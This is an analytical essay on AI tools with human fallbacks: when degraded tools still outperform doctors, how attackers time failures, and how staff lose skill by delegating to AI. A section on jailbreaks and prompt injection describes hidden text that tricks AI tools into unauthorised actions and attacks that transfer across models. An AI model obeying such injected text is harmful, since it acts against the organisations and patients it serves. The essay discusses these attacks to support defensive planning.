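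### When a degraded tool is still the better choice

A high ratio doesn't by itself justify switching to people. In the 95/5 example, the tool's ratio is 20, but it still fails on only 20 percent of crisis scans, while the doctors fail on 50 percent. Turning it off would make things much worse. Replacing the tool with unaided doctors reduces errors only if

crisis-to-ordinary ratio > doctors' crisis error rate / tool's ordinary error rate

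Here the right-hand side is 50 / 1, so the tool would have to get more than 50 times worse before the doctors were the better choice. People also make more mistakes when a disease is new or the waiting room is full, so comparing the tool under those conditions with a rested expert is biased against the tool. Other fallbacks also get worse in unusual conditions, as the physics-based ensemble did on record heat.

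Newer general-purpose models are also likely to handle unusual conditions better than the hospital models of 2020. The Southampton model learned from 40,309 visits to one hospital and could use only a fixed list of inputs. A general-purpose model learns from text and images from around the world, so a disease that is new to one hospital may already be in its training data. When a disease is new everywhere, staff can give the model the latest medical guidance in plain language, without waiting for a retrained version. The advance from the older weather models to the ensembles shows that a weakness in one generation of AI needn't persist in the next.

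But broad training doesn't remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues list large language models among the systems that researchers have seen perform poorly outside their training data. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out such limits in weather models.

An average error rate can also hide the cases that matter. A tool that fails on 20 percent of crisis scans might read nearly all the fractures correctly but get almost every case of a new infection wrong. Doctors who do worse than the tool overall could still be much better on the infection. The hospital would then do best to use the tool for fractures and have doctors read the suspected infections. It can do this only if it knows which scans the tool gets wrong.

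The most direct test would have a current general-purpose model and unaided doctors read the same ordinary and crisis scans from one hospital. Scans from old crises are unsuitable because a model trained in 2026 was probably trained on years of COVID-19 scans and papers. Researchers can get around this by removing the extreme cases from the training data and retraining the model, as Wessel and colleagues suggest for weather. Retraining is practical for a weather model but far more expensive for a large general-purpose one, and outsiders can't do it without the developer's help. Even in weather forecasting, some of the newest models belong to big technology companies and aren't publicly available, Zhang told Physics World.

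## Attacks and jailbreaks: failures timed by an adversary

Most outages and wrong answers happen by accident, so an AI tool's past record is some guide to how it will do in future crises. The record is a much poorer guide when someone wants the tool to fail, because an attacker can pick the time when a failure does the most harm. A tool may also have an excellent record only because nobody has attacked it yet.

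### One weak week in fifty

Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital's defence against intruders works in 49 weeks out of 50 and fails in the other, perhaps because the only person who watches the alarms is on leave. If trouble arrives at a random time, it has a 2 percent chance of falling in the weak week. Although the defence is still 98 percent reliable on average, an attacker who can see which week is weak will wait for it and get in every time.

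The same thing happens to the formula for joint failure, which averages a(x)h(x) over all demands. An attacker who chooses the demand can put all the weight on the worst kind, so a maximum replaces the average:

P(both fail, attacker's choice) = max a(x)h(x)

In the 95/5 example, the average rate is 0.595 percent and the maximum, which occurs in crises, is 10 percent. These figures assume the attacker has done nothing to make the tool fail more often.

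This attacker can wait, can see the weakness and wants to do as much harm as possible. Few real attackers can do all of that. Take waiting first. If each week independently has a 2 percent chance of being weak, an attacker who can wait w weeks meets a weak one with probability

1 − 0.98ʷ

That is 8 percent for four weeks and 65 percent for a year. Waiting outside a network costs little. Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues (2026), in *Ransomware Under Pressure*, describe an attacker who tried passwords on and off for nearly a year before one worked. Waiting inside is riskier, because the defenders may notice. If they have a chance c of catching the intruder in each week that isn't weak, the intruder reaches a weak week with probability

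0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98c)

This is 17 percent when c is 10 percent, and 4 percent when c is 50 percent. So a hospital that looks for intruders also makes it harder for them to choose when to attack.

An attacker may also misjudge which week is weak. If four of the 49 sound weeks look like the weak one from outside, an attack timed by appearances succeeds one time in five, which is still ten times better than a random guess. Some weak periods, such as public holidays, are easy to identify. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, 78 percent of the 1,500 IT and security staff in a survey had cut their security monitoring teams by half or more at weekends and holidays.

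But attackers often don't need to time an attack, because the weakness is always there. *It takes two* (2025), a review of 413 break-ins by the security company Sophos, describes a customer whose remote-access equipment ran software more than a decade old. Intruders got in through it twice in 14 months. The customer said an update would take two months. Nine days after the second case closed, a third attack encrypted all of the customer's systems.

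Criminals mostly want money, so the least realistic assumption about them is that they want to do maximum harm. According to HSToday's summary of a 2025 review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), they look for victims that are likely to pay, are vulnerable to downtime and hold sensitive data. A hospital in a crisis is very vulnerable to downtime, so criminals seeking money often have reason to choose the same target as attackers seeking to do harm. But the two aims can also conflict. The criminals who crippled Ireland's public health service in May 2021 handed over the decryption key for free six days later, probably because the attack had drawn far more attention than they wanted.

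### What the attacker hits

An attack can reach a hospital's patients by three routes, and how well the human fallback protects them differs for each. One route is to attack only the AI tool. The doctors then take over with their telephone, whiteboard and image viewer, and patients are harmed only where the doctors fail too.

The attacker may instead disable the whole organisation, a deliberate common-cause failure that stops the tool and the doctors' equipment together. Sadayappan and colleagues found that ransomware groups, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, routinely delete backups and tamper with security software so that victims can't recover. When attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, they also interfered with the control centres' backup power and flooded a telephone line customers used to report faults.

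In the third route, an attacker uses AI to cause a crisis at a hospital without touching that hospital's own systems. For example, an AI-assisted attack on a neighboring hospital could divert its ambulances there, leaving a tool that still runs normally to handle twice as many patients.

The figures below apply the error rates of the 95/5 example to these cases and are all illustrative.

| Attack | Tool fails | Doctors fail | Both fail |
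|---|---|---|---|
| On the tool, on an ordinary day | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| On the tool, in a crisis | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| On the whole network, so nobody can open a scan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| On another hospital, causing a crisis at this one | 20% | 50% | 10% |

Training the doctors would help in every row except the third, where they need equipment that doesn't depend on the network. The table covers only attacks that make the tool stop. If an attack instead makes the tool produce convincing but wrong drafts, the doctors may do worse than they would with no draft.

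### Ransomware at nights, weekends and holidays

Security companies often say that ransomware attackers strike when staff are away, usually citing the share of attacks launched outside working hours. That share would be large even if attacks were spread evenly across the week, because 76 percent of the week falls outside a 40-hour working week and 70 percent falls outside a 50-hour one. The fair comparison is between the number of attacks per hour during working hours and the number per hour outside them.

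Google, whose Mandiant unit investigates break-ins, found that 76 percent of ransomware launches happened outside working hours. Sophos found 83 percent for 2024, and Sophos (2026) reported 88 percent, from a set of 661 cases between November 2024 and October 2025. The last two columns are calculated from these measured shares.

| Data | Launched outside working hours | Attacks per hour off duty, relative to working hours (40-hour week) | The same for a 50-hour week |
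|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 76% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Sophos, 2024 | 83% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Sophos, 2024–2025 | 88% | 2.3 | 3.1 |

So an attack is between one and three times as likely in an hour at night or at the weekend as in a working hour. The preference in the Sophos data is real but modest, and part of it may have nothing to do with the victims' staffing. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in the first half of 2023 most of Sophos' cases fell between 11 p.m. and 8 a.m. in the victim's time zone. For a company in New York, those hours cover most of a working day in Moscow, and many ransomware groups are Russian-speaking.

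The evidence for weekends is weaker still. Axios' *Staying on alert for after-hours cyberattacks* (2023) reports that 43 percent of attacks in the first half of that year were launched on a Friday or Saturday, compared with the 29 percent expected by chance. But that figure comes from only 80 Sophos cases, and Sophos's later review found no lasting preference for any day. Dark Reading's *Many Ransomware Attacks Can be Stopped Before They Begin* gives an older figure of 27 percent for weekend attacks, slightly below what chance would predict.

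The security company Semperis (2025) published the survey that IAPP describes. In a widely quoted finding, 52 percent of the organisations that had suffered ransomware attacks said they were attacked on a weekend or holiday. Weekends and ten public holidays make up about 31 percent of the year. But the figure could be high by chance alone if some organisations had suffered several attacks and answered yes when any of them fell on such a day. If each organisation had suffered two randomly timed attacks, 53 percent would have answered yes.

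Nights and weekends matter to a human fallback because fewer people are there to take over, but they aren't crises. Semperis also reports that attacks intensify around mergers and layoffs, which is closer to attackers exploiting disruption. For public emergencies, the evidence is mainly individual cases. In March 2020, an attack shut down the computers of the university hospital in Brno the day after the Czech government declared a state of emergency over COVID-19, and the hospital had to postpone operations. Criminals attack hospitals so often that some attacks will fall on such days by chance.

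Few intruders seem to wait for a crisis. In Sophos' latest data, the median time between a break-in and its discovery or end was three days. Google found that almost a third of attackers launched their ransomware within 48 hours of getting in. An attacker in a hurry can still easily choose to strike at night, but a pile-up or an epidemic seldom happens within a few days of a break-in.

### The satellite attack of February 2022

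The clearest case of deliberate timing is the attack on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of the network's modems. Ukraine's armed forces were among its customers. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia.

An attacker who is also about to invade can choose when the crisis will come. The 2022 attack is therefore a good model for attacks by states, though not for those by most criminals, and states account for much of the threat to essential services. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about three quarters had links to states.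 Many of these may have been spying, which works best when nothing visibly breaks, but a spy with access in peacetime could use it for sabotage later.

The attack did less damage to Ukraine's defence than it first seemed. A senior Ukrainian official initially called it a huge loss in communications, then explained that the military mainly used landlines and kept the satellite service as a reserve. The attackers had hit the backup, but the main system survived. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The turbines kept turning, and their operators had no crisis to deal with during the outage.

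### Navigation jamming near conflicts

Satellite navigation fails near wars because armed forces jam the signals to stop drones and guided weapons, and airliners and ships in the area lose the signal too. Jamming drowns out the signal, so the receiver shows no position, much like an outage. Spoofing sends a false signal, so the receiver shows a believable but wrong position, which is silent degradation. Spoofing is more dangerous for a crew that hasn't noticed it.

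Interference with satellite navigation closely follows the timing of fighting. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, it affected roughly 1,000 ships a day around the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz. In December 2024, the pilots of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost satellite navigation on their way into Grozny, which was under drone attack. Russian air defences then damaged the aircraft, and 38 people died when it crashed in Kazakhstan. The conflict had removed a navigation aid and endangered the aircraft at the same time, though nobody had jammed the signal to harm it.

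This supports the first premise more strongly than the ransomware data does, because the failures cluster around crises even when nobody targets the victim. An AI tool that relies on satellite positions, such as one that routes ambulances, would be exposed in the same way. But some jamming has become routine. Flight crews around the Baltic have encountered it on ordinary flights for years, often enough that they can plan for it and practise. In 2024 Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for about a month, until the airport had an approach that worked without satellites.

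### Attacks that take whatever is open

Many attackers don't choose their timing or their victims very carefully. In Sadayappan and colleagues' investigations for 2025, a third of ransomware attackers got in, or probably got in, by exploiting software flaws, mostly in widely used firewalls and remote-access products. An attacker who searches the internet for one of these flaws will find whichever organisations have it, including hospitals, schools and factories. Criminals have also moved towards smaller organisations, which tend to have weaker defences. Groups that publish stolen data listed almost 50 percent more victims in 2025 than in 2024, though this count is unreliable because some posts are exaggerated or repeated.

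Attacks that aren't timed to a crisis coincide with one only by chance, as accidents do, so an ordinary outage rate is a fair guide to their timing. They are more likely than an accident such as a botched software update to delete the backups too. Victims have become better at recovering, however. Nearly half of ransomware victims restored their data from backup in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2022, according to figures that Sadayappan and colleagues cite from another security company.

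### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

Sophos' review of cases up to October 2025 found that AI had changed little about how attackers behaved. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's announcement on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were using programs that the security industry had built to test its own defences, combined with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness, but AI found the old ones faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run.

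The FBI had issued its own alert that month, which Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces. Criminals had used one such program since August against banks, governments, energy companies and healthcare, among others. In some intrusions, they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. One campaign went through a cloud backup service and led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. An organisation may be relying on such a service to recover from an attack elsewhere.

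On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) of campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. A presidential order requires US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Skinner also notes that, despite the rise in attacks, officials attribute most of a recent run of US technology outages to technical faults.

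As attacks become more frequent, more of them will happen during crises, even if their timing stays random. It is less clear whether AI will also help attackers time their attacks better. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed and scale but not to change their goals. An attacker who wants a quick ransom will presumably keep attacking whatever systems are open. But one who wants to strike during a crisis no longer needs to be inside the network beforehand. If access takes three hours, someone who hears about a flood in the morning could be in a poorly defended hospital's network by the afternoon. The risk of being caught while waiting, which kept the probabilities low in the example of the weak week, would then matter much less.

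Defenders can easily detect the current attack programs because they are noisy, although later ones may be quieter. The NCSC also judged that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

### Jailbreaks as a shared weakness

An attacker can use a jailbreak to make a hospital's own tool break its rules, or to get a general chatbot to help prepare an attack on somebody else. Safeguards against the second use matter, but they can't stop an attacker who removes the safeguards from an open model. The NCSC's mention of open models suggests that this is already common.

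The first kind directly threatens the tool's users. Hospitals that rent the same model share its weaknesses, so an attack that works against one can work against the others. Different models can share weaknesses too. Researchers showed in 2023 that inputs developed against freely available models sometimes also worked on commercial models from several companies. A hospital with excellent security may therefore become vulnerable because of something a stranger discovered while testing another product.

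Hospitals can limit what a tricked model is able to do. The FBI warns that text hidden in emails, invoices or customer requests can trick an organisation's AI tools into unauthorised actions. It recommends that any system reading such material be unable to make payments or alter records without a person's approval. This protects the records, but a tool that only ranks scans can still do harm by ranking them wrongly.

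Jailbreaks also suit an attacker who wants to choose when to strike. An attacker who finds a weakness in a model that nobody else knows about can wait outside the hospital's network, where nobody will notice them. The main risk of waiting is that the supplier may update the model, or someone else may find and report the weakness first. The chance of this replaces c in the formula for the patient intruder. A supplier that looks hard for weaknesses in its model gives attackers less reason to save one for later.

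### Switching off a tool that still works

Once a weakness becomes public, a hospital may have to switch to its human fallback even though the tool is running normally, because nobody can tell whether the tool's answers are sound. There are precedents outside medicine. In May 2021, the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, found ransomware on its business computers. It shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution, although it had no evidence that the attackers had reached the controls. In July 2025, xAI temporarily stopped its chatbot Grok from posting text replies after it produced antisemitic messages, though the service had not gone down.

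How suspicious should a hospital be before it switches the tool off? Suppose it must rely either on the tool or on unaided doctors, and that a compromised tool would get every scan wrong. If q is the chance that the tool is compromised, switching it off reduces errors when

q > (doctors' error rate − tool's normal error rate) / (1 − tool's normal error rate)

With the illustrative rates from the 95/5 example, the threshold is 9 percent on an ordinary day and 37.5 percent in a crisis. The hospital should tolerate more doubt in a crisis because its doctors are doing much worse. The thresholds would be lower if the errors the attacker caused were more harmful than ordinary ones, for example if the attack made the tool miss only bleeds.

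An attacker could therefore exploit a rule that requires switching off the tool at the first sign of tampering. A believable claim to have broken into the tool might be enough to get it switched off on the worst night of the year. Automatic defences raise a similar problem. Because AI-assisted attacks move faster than people, the FBI advises organisations to set their systems to cut off compromised accounts and isolate affected machines automatically, and to let staff review the decision afterwards. That is sensible advice against an intruder, but it means the doctors could lose the tool, and perhaps the image viewer on the same network, without warning and before anyone has decided that they should take over.

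Restoring a tool takes longer after an attack than after an outage. People can usually go back to using a crashed service once it responds again, but after an attack someone first has to show that the tool is clean, and the staff who could do that are busy with everything else the attackers touched. Ireland's health service switched off all its IT systems on the morning of the 2021 attack, including ones the attackers hadn't encrypted. Restoring them took about four months, even with a free decryption key.

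## Loss of human skill when AI does the work

A fallback that has to last for months, as in Ireland after the 2021 attack, requires people who can still do the work by hand and the equipment to do it. The second premise of the case against human fallback is that people who rely on AI tools lose the ability to take over from them. This is partly due to *deskilling*, the loss of the skill to do a task unaided after a tool has been doing it, but an organisation can also lose the people and equipment it needs.

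### Four kinds of loss

An emergency department could lose its ability to read scans without its AI tool in four ways. Its experienced doctors may get worse for lack of practice. New doctors who train with the tool may never learn to read scans without it, which the review *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) calls "upskilling inhibition". The hospital may employ fewer doctors because each can read more scans with the tool. It may also throw out the plain image viewer and the whiteboard, or let their instructions go out of date.

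The speeds in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Loss | How fast it happens | What it takes to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff get worse | Months to years | Practice, which usually takes less time than learning did |
| Newcomers never learn | From the first intake, reaching most of the staff in 5 to 10 years | Full training, while someone can still teach it |
| Staff numbers fall | One budget round | Months of recruiting, or years if specialists must be trained |
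| Procedures and equipment disappear | A day for equipment, years for procedures | Money, and someone who remembers how it worked |

How soon the second loss matters depends on staff turnover. Suppose 10 percent of the doctors leave each year and every replacement has trained with the tool. The share of doctors who have ever worked without it is 0.9ᵗ after t years, which is 59 percent after five years and 35 percent after ten. With 20 percent turnover, the share falls to 33 percent after five years. The hospital may notice nothing at first, because the older doctors can still do the work during an outage.

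Weinschenk's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) describes a similar pattern in data centres. Some companies use AI to train recruits quickly for specific tasks and leave the difficult problems to a few experts. Weinschenk expects recruits with no prospects of advancement to leave sooner, which would speed up the loss of skill. Weinschenk bases this argument on interviews and research from other industries, as there is little direct research on data-centre staff.

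Some early evidence suggests that staff numbers are falling. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites two studies that found declines in junior hiring at firms that adopted AI. A firm that hires fewer juniors now will have fewer experienced people in ten years, unless it can hire them from elsewhere.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports on the closest case to lost procedures, a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, even though they were still employed and still knew accounting.

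### The Polish endoscopists

The best-known evidence that experienced staff get worse is Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied a tool that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

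The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. If adenomas were equally common in both groups, the doctors were finding about a fifth fewer of the patients who had them.

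But other things changed besides the tool. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with the tool, 74 percent more than in the first. The doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

The results with the tool switched on also raise doubts. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of those colonoscopies, below the original 28.4 percent, though the difference could be due to chance. If deskilling explains this fall, the loss of skill must have outweighed the tool's help. A change in patients or workload would explain both falls more simply. Budzyń and colleagues favor deskilling, and suggest that trials of such tools have exaggerated the benefits by comparing them with doctors whose unaided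 work had already got worse.

Some details are also reassuring. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost exactly the same rate in both periods, about 6 per 100 colonoscopies. Overall adenoma detection fell most at the two centres where it had started highest, and the researchers acknowledge that unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Three months is also a short time to forget a skill practised for 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when the tool was off. An earlier experiment found that doctors move their eyes less during a colonoscopy when they have such a tool. Attention could recover within days, whereas forgotten knowledge needs retraining, so a hospital would want to know which problem it has. Budzyń and colleagues later described their work as "hypothesis-generating".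 *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of research on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI tool, then with one, then without it again. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

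| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool than before getting it. But the 95 percent range for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 percent, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The tool had also given them no measurable help, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were on average about 17 months further into the study by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

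Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and had time to readjust. The Polish design is more relevant to outages, because doctors in an emergency department will have been using their tool until it stops, and most outages end within hours.

Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at one centre where half of the endoscopy units had a detection tool. In 4,712 matched colonoscopies, detection without the tool did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving. The study covered 53 endoscopists (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, called the evidence robust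 but noted that some of the researchers had developed the system and that none of the doctors were beginners.

In both Poland and Japan, doctors still did roughly half of their colonoscopies without the tool. These studies therefore provide little evidence about doctors who use a tool on every patient, as doctors in the imaginary emergency department do.

A fall as large as the Polish one would matter if it were real. Suppose the doctors in the 95/5 example correctly read 21 percent fewer scans than before, both in ordinary conditions and in crises. Their failure rate rises from 10 to 29 percent on ordinary scans and from 50 to 61 percent on crisis scans. Joint failures rise from 0.595 to 0.88 percent of all scans. Nearly two-thirds of that increase comes from ordinary conditions, where the doctors had more skill to lose. In an outage, when the doctors read every scan, they would fail on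 31 percent of a typical year's scans instead of 12 percent.

### People who learn with AI

The evidence about newcomers is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign who learns with AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest such trials, with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. As Fan summarises it, students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without it, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students given a version that offered hints instead of solutions did 127 percent better in practice, and their exam scores were not detectably lower than those of students who had never had AI.

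The 17 percent difference between students who practised with GPT-4 and students who practised alone measures skill that the first group never acquired. As far as anyone knows, none of these students forgot anything they had already learned.

Professionals learning something new can have the same problem. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026) at Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a task with a programming library they did not know, and half were prompted to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill they would need if the assistant started making mistakes. The AI group also did not finish the task significantly faster. The quiz measured what the engineers remembered of one short exercise, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up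 with more experience.

The losses can last for weeks. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. They scored 3.9 points higher on a test a week later. Neither test allowed AI. Students with access to AI spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching.

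These students were learning facts about a topic, and facts may be easier to learn from a chatbot than problem-solving. What people ask the AI to do also seems to matter. Most users in Contractor and Reyes' trial had AI explain things. The few who had it write for them produced better essays at the time, but had no advantage a week later, when they wrote without it.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar split in much shorter experiments. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, and only some of them could use GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57 percent of these, and the other group solved 74 percent. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the first 12, and some weak participants in the AI group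 probably stayed in because GPT-5 had solved the problems for them.

A second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with people who had been given AI solving 71 percent of the problems, compared with 77 percent for people without it. Those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. The groups had done equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the AI, so some other difference between the groups could explain the result.

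People don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. The AI group had missed some practice and perhaps got used to not trying, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. The result is better evidence about how a human fallback would perform in the first minutes of an outage than about long-term skill.

Observational studies have similar findings but are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Those who asked may already have found the puzzles harder. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI-reliant practice were associated with slower improvement, except among users who had qualified for elite competitions.

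AI may also teach people on the job. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer-support agents. Agents with two months' experience and an AI assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The assistant's help alone could explain that result, but the original study also found that during outages, agents who had used the assistant for a while still handled chats faster than before they had it. This is unusually direct evidence about how people perform in an outage, and it favours the human fallback. Agents could read and copy the assistant's suggested replies, so each suggestion was also an example to learn from.

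Experience may affect how much people learn this way. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones. A hospital may therefore be wrong to assume that its newcomers will learn much from the tool's drafts.

### How long unused skills last

Autopilots have done much of the flying on airliners for decades, so airline pilots have had longer than most workers to lose their skills to automation. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

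Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) are less confident about hand-flying, concluding that automation wears away the fine control it requires. Casner and colleagues' study can't show how much skill its pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before they began using automation. But reading a scan is mostly thinking, so the skills at risk in the emergency department are probably closer to the ones the pilots struggled with.

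A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues found a similar difference in people who had stopped practising altogether. After more than a year, their performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower on average, enough to take an average performer down to the bottom 8 percent of the original group. Physical tasks held up better than mental ones. Many participants had only recently learned the task, so the figure probably overstates what an experienced doctor would lose in a year.

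Some knowledge lasts for decades. Bahrick (1984) tested people up to 50 years after they had studied Spanish at school. They forgot a lot in the first few years, but kept much of what was left for another 25 years. A doctor who read scans unaided for 20 years before the AI tool arrived may similarly keep a good part of the skill, while one who did so only during six months of training has much less skill to keep.

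### A model of practice and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a mathematical model of how people lose skill when they hand work to AI. H is human capability, from 0 for none to 1 for full skill, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate. Capability changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part describes learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, so this part includes the factor 1 − D. They learn slowly when they know almost nothing, faster once they have some skill, and slowly again near mastery. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, allows someone with no skill to start learning. The second part describes forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

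If D stays fixed, H settles where the two parts are equal. Dropping ε and dividing both parts by H gives α(1 − H)(1 − D) = βD, so

H = 1 − (β/α) × D/(1 − D)

Here D/(1 − D) is the number of tasks people delegate for each one they do themselves. The following values are illustrative and use β/α = 0.1.

| Share of tasks delegated | Delegated tasks per task done by hand | Capability H |
|---|---|---|
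| 50% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.1 |
| 91% or more | 10 or more | 0 |

Delegating the first half of the work removes a tenth of the skill, but raising the delegated share from 80 to 90 percent removes half of it. If this is roughly right, the endoscopy studies would show little lasting loss, because their doctors still did about half the work unaided. The emergency department, which sends every scan to its tool, would be at much greater risk. However, a doctor who studies each scan before looking at the draft is still practising, so the loss depends on how much of the thinking is delegated rather than how many scans go to the tool.

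In the full model, D changes too:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability, measured on the same scale as H, and D̄ is the average delegation in the group. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others in their group delegate. Delegation then lowers H, which makes the AI look even better by comparison.

Park and colleagues simulated this for 100 people over 200 time steps, with some random variation. Capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at K = 0.90 and 0.045 at K = 0.95. They call K ≈ 0.85 a critical threshold. By their comparison of test scores, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025, which would put today's AI well past the threshold.

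The simulations also included AI failures, which temporarily forced everyone to work by hand. At K = 0.9, capability settled at 0.127 if the AI never failed and at 0.346, or 2.7 times as high, if it was unavailable in 25 percent of time steps. In other runs with the AI unavailable 5 percent of the time, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without it raised capability by 92 percent, from 0.159 to 0.305.

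These gains look large partly because they start from a low base. A group with a capability of 0.305 has lost more than two-thirds of its skill, and it took 40 percent unaided work to raise simulated capability above 0.5. No hospital would accept a tool that was down a quarter of the time. In Wu's outage registry, Anthropic's developer services were disrupted roughly 5 percent of the time, and at that rate the simulated capability is 0.16.

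### Problems with the model's evidence

Park and colleagues took their forgetting rates from four earlier findings, using

β = −ln(1 − loss) / time

| Group | Loss they used | Time | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Polish endoscopists | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.02 per week |
| Users of satellite navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.01 per month |
| Airline pilots | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

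Each rate comes from a single data point. As Park and colleagues acknowledge, any model of this kind with one adjustable constant will fit a single point perfectly. In the same units, the endoscopists' rate is more than 40 times the pilots'. Park and colleagues report a factor of about 25, but they compare a rate per session with a rate per month.

The formula also assumes that people delegate everything and learn nothing in the meantime. The Polish doctors used the tool in 53 percent of their colonoscopies after its introduction. At that level of delegation, the forgetting rate in the model would have to be at least twice as high to produce the same loss. The students' 17 percent figure did not measure forgetting.

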